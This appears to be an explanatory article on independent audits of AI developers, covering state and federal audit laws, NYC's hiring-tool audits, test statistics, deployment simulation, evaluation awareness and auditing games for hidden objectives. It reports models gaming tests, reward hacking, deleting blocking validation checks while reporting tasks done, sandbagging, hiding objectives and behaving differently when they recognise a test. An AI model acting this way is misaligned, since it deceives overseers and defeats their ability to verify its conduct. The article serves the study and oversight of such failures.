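Illinois has the first US state law to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The law shares most of its definitions and thresholds with the California and New York laws, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, but neither of those has an equivalent audit requirement.

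The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Each year, an outside auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with this duty and the others in the same section, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The assessment must cover whether the developer has given senior staff real authority over those controls.

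The Act settles several of the terms that developers and evaluators have been fighting over in private contracts:

- neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings;
- the auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies;
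- within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, but the Act doesn't let it suppress the audit report, which many private contracts would allow.

If the coding agent's developer had put its promise of an alignment review into its Illinois framework, the auditor would test that promise much as described above, and would then have to decide whether five exceptions in 30 amount to substantial compliance. The Act defines neither "substantially complied" nor "material deviations". Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no generally accepted standards exist for AI audits of this kind, so two competent auditors could disagree.

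Much of alignment also falls outside the Act. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, a model must help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, or evade control. A framework must cover the risk that models used inside the company will get around oversight, but it doesn't have to cover an agent that routinely reads files it shouldn't.

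The auditor may still have to look at outcomes in one case, when checking a developer's statements. The section under audit also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. If a developer had stated publicly that its models never tried to evade monitoring, an auditor could hardly judge compliance without checking whether they had. However, a false statement isn't a breach if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith.

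Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to need an audit, so developers will probably worry more about what the published report reveals.

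### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require more of auditors. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with several colleagues. Its requirements would vary with the developer's size and include independent audits, incident reports and risk-management frameworks, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

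The government would license private verification organisations to do the audits. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this approach, says the bill would hold developers and verifiers to one standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". A verifier would therefore have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, as well as whether the developer had kept its promises. In the example of the 120 releases, it could fail a company that had reviewed every release but tested for the wrong things.

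That would be an advance, but "adequate" is no easier to audit than "appropriate". Fathom also wants verifiers to compete, but if developers can choose among them, a lenient verifier may win business, as lenient pollution auditors did in Gujarat. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work didn't hold up in practice. That threat is useful, but with catastrophic risks, revocation may come too late. Fathom itself wants the government to have more power to make companies close gaps early.

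CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the plan for outside reviews, but the bill has moved slowly. In September it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December.

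After the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, Trahan began to rewrite the bill. The original would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in several areas, including third-party audits. The outline she released on 19 November would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It isn't clear whether the Illinois audit would count as more protective, since Illinois law requires auditors to answer an easier question.

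*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November. If the House doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, the bill lapses and must be reintroduced. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), such rules have support in both parties, but the timing is uncertain while different parties control Congress and the White House.

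States may not want to wait. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December at which the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to the federal proposal's three-year limit on state action because "three years is a lifetime in AI."

### New York City's law on hiring tools

Nobody knows yet how the Illinois audits will turn out, but New York City already requires audits of hiring software. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, Local Law 144 took effect on 1 January 2023, and the department began enforcing it on 5 July that year. Employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor examine it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

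This audit measures outcomes. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group selected at the highest rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

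*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, looked at whether employers were following the law a few months after enforcement began. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report.

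The researchers couldn't tell whether the roughly 95% of employers without a report were breaking the law, because the law applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces a human decision. A tool meets this test if, for example, its score outweighs every other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool meets it, and two companies with identical software can have different duties. A missing report might mean that the employer had no such tool, considered its tool exempt or was breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

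The researchers could count the reports that existed, but they had no list of the employers that should have had one. An auditor who took the list of releases from the safety team's folder would have a similar problem, because the folder might not include every release.

The published results also looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a motive to withhold a bad ratio, because it could help someone sue them for discrimination, while the city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day. The pattern is what one would expect if employers had hidden bad results on a large scale, but Wright and colleagues can't prove that they did.

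Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months, 116 audits in 44 reports. They judged the audits inadequate as evaluations of bias, partly because so many applicants' sex or ethnicity was missing. Missing data can hide a larger disparity. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.84. It also advances 10 of another 40 applicants who didn't give their sex. If all 40 were women, the true ratio would be about 0.74.

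In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read policies, made test calls to the city's 311 helpline and repeated the city's review of 32 companies.

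The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but most phone complaints probably never arrived. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls were misdirected. Timko and Schmidt write that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

City officials had found one problem among the 32 companies. When the Comptroller's staff repeated the review, they found at least 17 potential problems, some of which concerned the quality of the audits or the independence of the auditors. DLA Piper reports that when judging possible violations, the department did not use its written "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews or consult the technical experts available elsewhere in the city government.

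The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. The lack of evidence isn't very reassuring, because the department's complaint line didn't work. The comparison of 32 companies doesn't help either, because the city took them from researchers' lists of companies that had published audits, which left out employers that hadn't. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations beyond complaints or to fully investigate the 17 potential problems.

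New York's Local Law 144 suggests that auditors need to check paperwork as well as measure results. The law required results, but they turned out to be of little use because nobody had reliably checked which employers needed an audit, whether the data were complete or whether employers published what the auditors found.

Illinois has avoided some of this. It uses a developer's computing power and revenue to decide whether the developer needs an audit, so a developer can't escape by describing its software differently. The attorney general will receive every redacted report, but state officials still have to read those reports closely. When two groups of officials in New York reviewed the same 32 companies, one group missed at least 16 potential problems that the other found.

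## Testing how the model behaves

The coding agent's developer claims that the agent exceeds its permissions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 internal tasks. To check this, the auditor has to give the agent tasks and watch what it does, because signed reviews and release records can't confirm the rate.

Auditors mostly test a model's behavior in one of two ways. They can write fixed scenarios and score each run against a rule. Or they can have the new model continue real conversations and tasks from the past, a method called deployment simulation.

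### Fixed scenarios

An auditor designs a fixed scenario around a specific failure to test for, such as the agent using someone else's credentials. The auditor builds an imitation of part of the company's systems, puts a broken program in it and leaves a colleague's password in a nearby file. The auditor then gives the agent an ordinary instruction to repair the program, along with written permissions that forbid it to use other people's accounts.

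The auditor writes the scoring rule before running the test. In this test, trying to log in with the password is a breach, but opening the file while looking for the bug is not. The auditor then runs the agent many times, because the same model can act differently on the same task. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model, applies the rule to the record of each run.

In its post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI says it uses fixed tests to track progress and to notice when a known problem returns. The tasks stay the same, so if version 5 of the agent scores worse than version 4, the agent has probably changed. An auditor can also set up situations that would be too dangerous to wait for in real use.

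But these tests cover only known failures, and they become outdated because a scenario that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. OpenAI finds that newer models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, made-up data and obstacles that look designed to test something.

To estimate the rate of breaches in real work from a test score, the auditor also needs to know how often the tested situation arises. Suppose the agent uses the password in 5% of test runs. Few real tasks expose a password, but if 1 in 1,000 does, this failure alone would cause about 1 breach in 20,000 tasks, which is half of what the developer's claim allows.

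### Deployment simulation

Deployment simulation avoids that problem by starting from a random sample of real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does it:

1. They sample recent conversations with an older model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has seen before.
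4. Graders count each known kind of misbehaviour, and the share of responses that contain it becomes the forecast for real use.
5. After release, the same graders count misbehaviour in real conversations, and the researchers compare the result with the forecast.

The researchers tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They compared it with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts in 13 cases where the real rate of some misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in seven. The simulation's forecasts of the rates were generally within a factor of two to five.

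That is impressive for a forecast made without inventing any scenarios, but an auditor couldn't yet rely on it for a tight limit. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before worked about as well overall. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, though it did better where the rates had changed a lot. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might fix.

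Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their next step depends on what their tools return. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so a second language model simulates the tools. At first, an automated judge asked to pick out the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. Giving the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time and other aids raised that to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

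OpenAI has used the method on work much like the coding agent's. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, simulation on OpenAI employees' coding tasks predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would seriously overreach in about 1 in 400 tasks. OpenAI counted an action as serious overreach if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object to it. The fictional developer claims a rate 25 times lower, under a broader definition of a breach.

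An outside auditor needs the developer's records to do this well. Williams and colleagues also made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Those forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. An auditor without access to a developer's records could use WildChat for a rough check on a chatbot, but it contains nothing resembling the coding agent's work.

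Neither method is good at finding very rare failures. As Williams and colleagues point out, a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of 1 million. OpenAI therefore also monitors live use and runs its auditor agents.

### How the auditor's choices change the result

Two auditors can test the same model and get very different results, because each is testing the model together with the setup they put around it. Developers call much of this setup the "harness". It includes the tools the model can use, how it keeps track of earlier steps, and what happens when an action fails.

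The test budget also affects how a model behaves. OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators cites tests of cyberattack skills by the UK's AI Security Institute. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top of the range. A low budget can hide misbehaviour for the same reason it hides skill. The coding agent might work within its permissions for 50 steps, then start looking for a way around a restriction at step 200. OpenAI saw something like this with its long-running model, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

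An agent told to finish the job whatever it takes will probably overstep more often than one told to ask first, so the auditor should choose instructions that fit the claim being tested. This claim is about ordinary internal work, so the agent should have its usual tools, standing instructions and time limits. If the developer had claimed that nobody could push the agent into a serious breach, the auditor would have to push as hard as a determined person would.

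The grader can also miss breaches. If it catches three in four, 30,000 runs with no reported breach provide only about as much evidence as 22,500 runs with a perfect grader. The auditor can estimate the grader's miss rate by planting known breaches among the records and counting how many it reports. A grader may do better if it can read the model's written reasoning. In the WildChat tests, forecasts of misaligned behaviour were off by a factor of 2.5 when graders could read the reasoning and 3.1 when they couldn't, though that difference may be due to chance.

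### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the auditor tests the coding agent against a limit of 1 breach in 10,000 tasks and finds no breaches in 3,000 runs. An agent that breached in 1 task in 2,000, five times the limit, would produce the same result about 22% of the time, so the result is not strong evidence that the agent meets the limit.

If the true breach rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no breach in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Auditors commonly look for the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, which is the 95% upper bound. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the real rate were any higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance.

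With 3,000 clean runs, the auditor can say only that the rate is probably below 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. To support the developer's claim, the auditor needs about 30,000 clean runs.

Even a good agent could fail this test. If the agent's real rate is 1 in 20,000, half the rate the claim allows, it still has a 78% chance of at least one breach in 30,000 runs. After one breach, the bound becomes about 4.7/n, so the auditor would need about 47,000 runs in total to bring it below 1 in 10,000. The auditor should decide in advance how many runs to do and how to respond to a breach, because adding runs until the bound meets the claim invalidates the 95% confidence level.

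The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Writing 300 scenarios and running each 100 times takes much less work than writing 30,000 scenarios, but if the agent has not borrowed a password in 99 runs of a scenario, the hundredth adds little evidence. In the extreme case where all runs of a scenario turn out the same way, the auditor effectively has only 300 observations, and the bound is 1 in 100.

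Most cases fall in between. A formula from survey statistics adjusts for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per scenario and r measures how alike those runs are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different scenarios) to 1 (always the same outcome). With 100 runs per scenario and an r of 0.1, the 30,000 runs are equivalent to about 2,750 independent runs, and the bound is roughly 1 in 900. The auditor can't estimate r from a clean set of results, because every run came out the same. Changing the file names or the colleague's name does little to lower r if the agent faces the same decision each time.

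Finally, the bound holds only for the kinds of situation the auditor sampled. For example, the office agent's release tests left out loosely worded instructions. Suppose 10% of the coding agent's real tasks have loosely worded instructions, but none of the test tasks do. If the agent breaches in 1 in 100 of the loosely worded tasks, its overall rate is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit, and the auditor could run a million more of the same tests without detecting the problem. Deployment simulation handles this better because its tasks come from real work, but employees may give next quarter's agent new kinds of work.

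### Whether the model recognises the test

These calculations assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use. It may behave differently if it has evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises a test and might change its behaviour as a result.

Researchers have several ways to measure whether a model can tell tests from real use. They can search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. They can show it the record of a session and ask whether the session was a test or real use. With white-box access, they can look for internal signals that differ between the two. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found such signals in all six models it examined.

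Auditors can measure how well a model recognizes tests by showing it recorded sessions, even without access to its internals. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test session as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each developer's family did best. The method is biased by the choice of prompt, since prompts that drew out awareness well in one model were sometimes little better than chance in another, and by which company's model produced the real sessions.

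The type of test makes a huge difference. Williams and colleagues applied three measures to GPT-5.2, including "metagaming", which is reasoning about how the overseers will check or score the work:

| Measure | Real use | Deployment simulation | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, says the session is a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
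| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| The model's reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% | 76.03% |

The figures in the first row may be less alarming than they look, because a model that can identify a test when asked might never consider the question while working. The second and third rows are closer to what an auditor needs to know, but they cover only what the model writes down. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that monitors will miss models that act on awareness they never state. Transformer reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test much less often than its predecessor, and that OpenAI cautioned the model might still be recognising tests without saying so. Anthropic also says its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers currently believe,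 according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

Anthropic tries to get around this by looking inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses its results for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each session from an automated audit, and a judge scored the session from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of sessions, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much test awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even of whether the behaviour got better or worse.

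### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

Models may behave better when they know they are being tested, as they did in the tests where this awareness reduced scheming. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reports that covert harmful behaviour also rose when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test.

A small experiment in November 2026 had a similar result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a programming task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate changed little, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single task. Fable 5.2 still cheated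 on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had an accidental flaw, so a low rate on planted opportunities may be weak evidence of its honesty elsewhere.

Other studies find much weaker effects. Knecht and co-authors found that reasoning models' statements that they are in a test have little effect on what they do, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models by Sheshadri and co-authors, in which only five showed a compliance gap of more than 1% between when they believed they were being observed and when they did not.

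*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined whether six models respected warnings they came across while working. It compared a safety test with similar moments in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Unexpectedly, all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

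Success seems to have depended on what the model thought the test was for. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that guessed it was about resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads, succeeded only 22.8% of the time. They presumably mistook the warning for an attack and ignored it.

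A correlation like that could have other causes, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the right objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered it. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a related pattern in another model, Qwen3-32B, which complied with requests far more often when it interpreted a test as measuring its abilities than when it interpreted the test as measuring safety.

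Hsu and Arnesen matched tests to real cases only approximately and studied only six models. Still, the study helps explain why experiments on awareness disagree, since the thought "this is a test" can lead a model to quite different conclusions about what to do. It also suggests that fixed tests can be useful for ranking models. The test gave the wrong rate, but OpenAI notes that models with better scores on it tended to do better in real use too.

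The coding agent's auditor can measure the effect directly by running matched scenarios with and without cues that suggest a test. The auditor must use scenarios where the agent breaches fairly often, say in 10% of runs, because if there are no breaches with or without the cues, the auditor can't tell whether the cues affect the agent's behavior.

Suppose the agent recognised 20% of the 30,000 clean runs as tests, and the auditor doesn't know how that affected its behaviour. The cautious course is to exclude those 6,000 runs. That leaves 24,000, so the bound is 3/24,000, or 1 in 8,000, and the evidence no longer supports the claim. The auditor would need 37,500 runs to have 30,000 left after the exclusions. If the agent recognised the same share of tests as the most aware model in Hsu and Arnesen's study, only about 4,900 runs would remain and the bound would be about 1 in 1,600.

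Leaving runs out only partly solves the problem. The agent may have recognised the test in the runs with the most tempting opportunities for a breach, in which case the remaining 24,000 cover only work with less temptation. The auditor also can't remove runs in which the agent recognised the test without showing it. Making the tests more realistic would be better than discounting the results more heavily.

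An auditor may reasonably decide that the tests can't support any conclusion. According to a LessWrong thread by Ivanov, Apollo Research did so with Claude Opus 4.6, citing the model's strong awareness of being tested as a reason it couldn't properly evaluate the model's alignment.

### Declining to endorse a number

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 50% reliability, using tasks that were mostly about software and took people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

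The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting cheating as failure can make a model look less capable than it is, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success rewards skill at finding loopholes. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR published all three figures, rather than only the 11.3 hours from its standard method, and said it considered none of them a robust measurement.

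METR still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to review and approve the post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR was measuring ability, but alignment tests can have the same problem, and are probably more prone to it, because they measure rule-breaking itself. Suppose the coding agent completes its 30,000 runs without touching a password or a forbidden account, but in 40 of them it opens the file that contains the scoring rule. Nothing in its instructions or permissions allows that, so these are breaches under the definition the auditor wrote beforehand, and the rate is 1 in 750. The developer objects that real projects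 contain no scoring files. If the auditor excludes those runs, the bound is about 1 in 10,000 and the claim narrowly holds.

The auditor shouldn't drop the 40 runs after seeing how they affect the result. But 1 in 750 isn't a trustworthy estimate of breaches in real work, since the agent may have opened the file only because it recognised a test. The auditor should report both figures without endorsing either as the agent's breach rate, and tell readers that the agent opened a file without permission when doing so could improve its score.

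METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR said it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, since the models could have learned to evade detection. It added that a traditional test before release can't rule this out, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

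## Searching for hidden objectives and unlisted failures

The coding agent could finish all 30,000 test runs without a breach, and without recognising any of them as a test, and still miss its objective because of a fault that nobody thought to test for. Suppose that when a validation check (code that rejects bad data) stops it from finishing a task, it sometimes deletes the check and reports the task as done. If a check blocks it in 1 task in 100, and it deletes 1 in 25 of those checks, it commits 1 breach in 2,500 tasks, four times the developer's limit. The tests can't reveal this fault because none of their scenarios contains a check that blocks the agent.

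According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company's auditor agents have also caught real models removing validation checks that blocked their progress. To find such a fault before customers do, an auditor has to search without knowing what to look for.

### Why a model can pass every listed test

The simplest reason to search for unlisted failures is that fixed tests cover only known ones. When OpenAI's auditor agents find a gap in its tests, the company confirms the finding and writes new tests.

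Training can make the problem worse. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) warn in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Paul Christiano, whose lectures the piece introduces, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. If he is right, a model's scores on the listed tests can improve while the underlying fault remains.

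The coding agent would then have a hidden objective, a goal that its ordinary answers don't reveal. It would be trying to make tasks look finished, whether or not the user's problem was solved. If someone asked whether it deletes checks, it would say no.

A model can also mislead testers by deliberately performing below its ability, which is called sandbagging. This matters to an alignment audit because developers decide which safeguards a model needs partly by testing what it can do. A model that hides its skill at breaking into computer systems may end up with weaker safeguards than it needs.

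### Ways to search, and the access they need

An auditor can search for an unknown fault in the model's behaviour, its training data, its earlier versions or its internal workings.

| Method | What the auditor does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended probing | Tries many situations and follows up anything odd | The model's inputs and outputs, preferably with its written reasoning and without filters |
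| Inspecting training data | Looks for exercises that rewarded bad behaviour | Datasets, training exercises and scoring rules |
| Comparing checkpoints | Gives the same tasks to copies of the model saved at different stages of training | The saved copies, and records of what changed between them |
| Analysing internal representations | Looks for signs of the fault in the model's internal activity | White-box access |

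Probing needs the least access, but the auditor has to test many kinds of situation. Suppose there are 300 plausible kinds, only one triggers the coding agent's fault, and the auditor can do only 1,200 runs. Testing 12 kinds at random, 100 times each, gives about a 4% chance of seeing the agent delete a check. Testing all 300 kinds four times each raises the chance to about 15%.

That is still poor, so a good auditor follows up on hints. If the agent edits a file next to the check in one run, the auditor can make the check a bigger obstacle in the next. OpenAI's auditor agents do this by changing the task or the environment after each response, and OpenAI gives them a lot of computing power.

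Small differences in an auditor's access can greatly affect what probing reveals. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the model's raw written reasoning and a "railfree" version of the model as well as the final one. An auditor with only the public product may see a filter block an action and learn little about what the model would have done next.

Training data can reveal a fault that an auditor would probably miss in conversations with the model. The coding agent's auditor might search the training exercises for validation checks and find 300 exercises in which the scorer looked only at whether the program ran, so deleting the check would have earned full marks. The auditor then has a specific suspicion to test. But the auditor had to think of searching for checks, and nobody can read all the data used to train a large model.

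Comparing checkpoints can show when a fault appeared. Suppose the agent deleted 1 in 10 obstructive checks halfway through training, and 1 in 25 by the end, after the developer started penalising the deletions its monitor caught. The penalty may have partly worked, or the agent may have learned to delete checks in ways the monitor doesn't notice. The auditor should therefore look closely at the remaining deletions, and should generally investigate sudden improvements as carefully as sudden declines.

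Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues for combining this sort of evidence. The assessment it proposes would cover intermediate checkpoints, records of the model's attempts during training, reward signals, datasets, and how the developer responded to warning signs. The developer's response is a control, which the auditor could examine using records that developers may already keep. OpenAI, for example, tracks signs of misalignment through training and uses them when deciding whether to continue, change or pause a run.

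To analyse internal representations, the auditor studies activations, the lists of numbers a model computes to produce each word. A probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise a pattern in activations, such as one that accompanies deception. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features that people can often name, such as "criticism of government". An activation oracle is a language model that describes activations in ordinary words. These tools could in principle detect something the model never writes down, but interpreting their results has proved difficult.

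### Known-answer trials

An auditor who finds nothing may have examined a sound model or may have searched badly. Researchers test how good auditors are by running known-answer trials, often called auditing games. One team plants a fault in a model, and another team, which doesn't know what the fault is, tries to find it. The organisers can then count how often the searchers succeed. If they include some sound models, they can also count false alarms.

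Later trials build on *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., March 2025). Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective involving reward hacking, which it concealed under questioning, and had four teams of people investigate it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. This result is encouraging, but all four teams examined the same model, and the trial included no models without hidden objectives to test for false alarms.

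Human trials are also hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't play again. In July 2025 Anthropic researchers announced three AI agents that could do parts of the work:

- An investigator searches for a model's fault using conversation, data analysis and interpretability tools, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*.
- An evaluation agent takes a behaviour that worries someone and writes tests for it. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the researchers report that 88% of its tests measured what they were supposed to.
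- A red-teaming agent holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It found seven of ten planted behaviours.

The investigator agent worked on the same model as the human teams and did much worse. It identified the right cause in 10% to 13% of attempts, or 42% when another agent pooled the findings of several investigations, according to *When AI Snitches*, a summary of the work by the software vendor Maxim. The comparison is rough because only four human teams took part and they worked under different conditions from the agents.

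Later in 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that lets other researchers automate such searches. A researcher writes a short description of what to explore. AI agents then simulate the setting, talk to the model over many turns and do a first analysis of the transcripts. Anthropic says researchers can test a hypothesis about a model this way in minutes, much faster than building the environments and reading the transcripts by hand.

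### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, built a much larger trial called AuditBench. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations on AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. None of the models readily discloses its behaviour.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and succeeded if any described the planted behaviour. The researchers tried 13 set-ups and ran each 16 times on every model.

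| Set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied prompts that make the target continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many varied prompts that make the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many varied openings that the target must continue in its reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a white-box tool that adjusts activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

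In the three best set-ups, a second model wrote the varied prompts and collected the answers. When the investigator had to use the same techniques by itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

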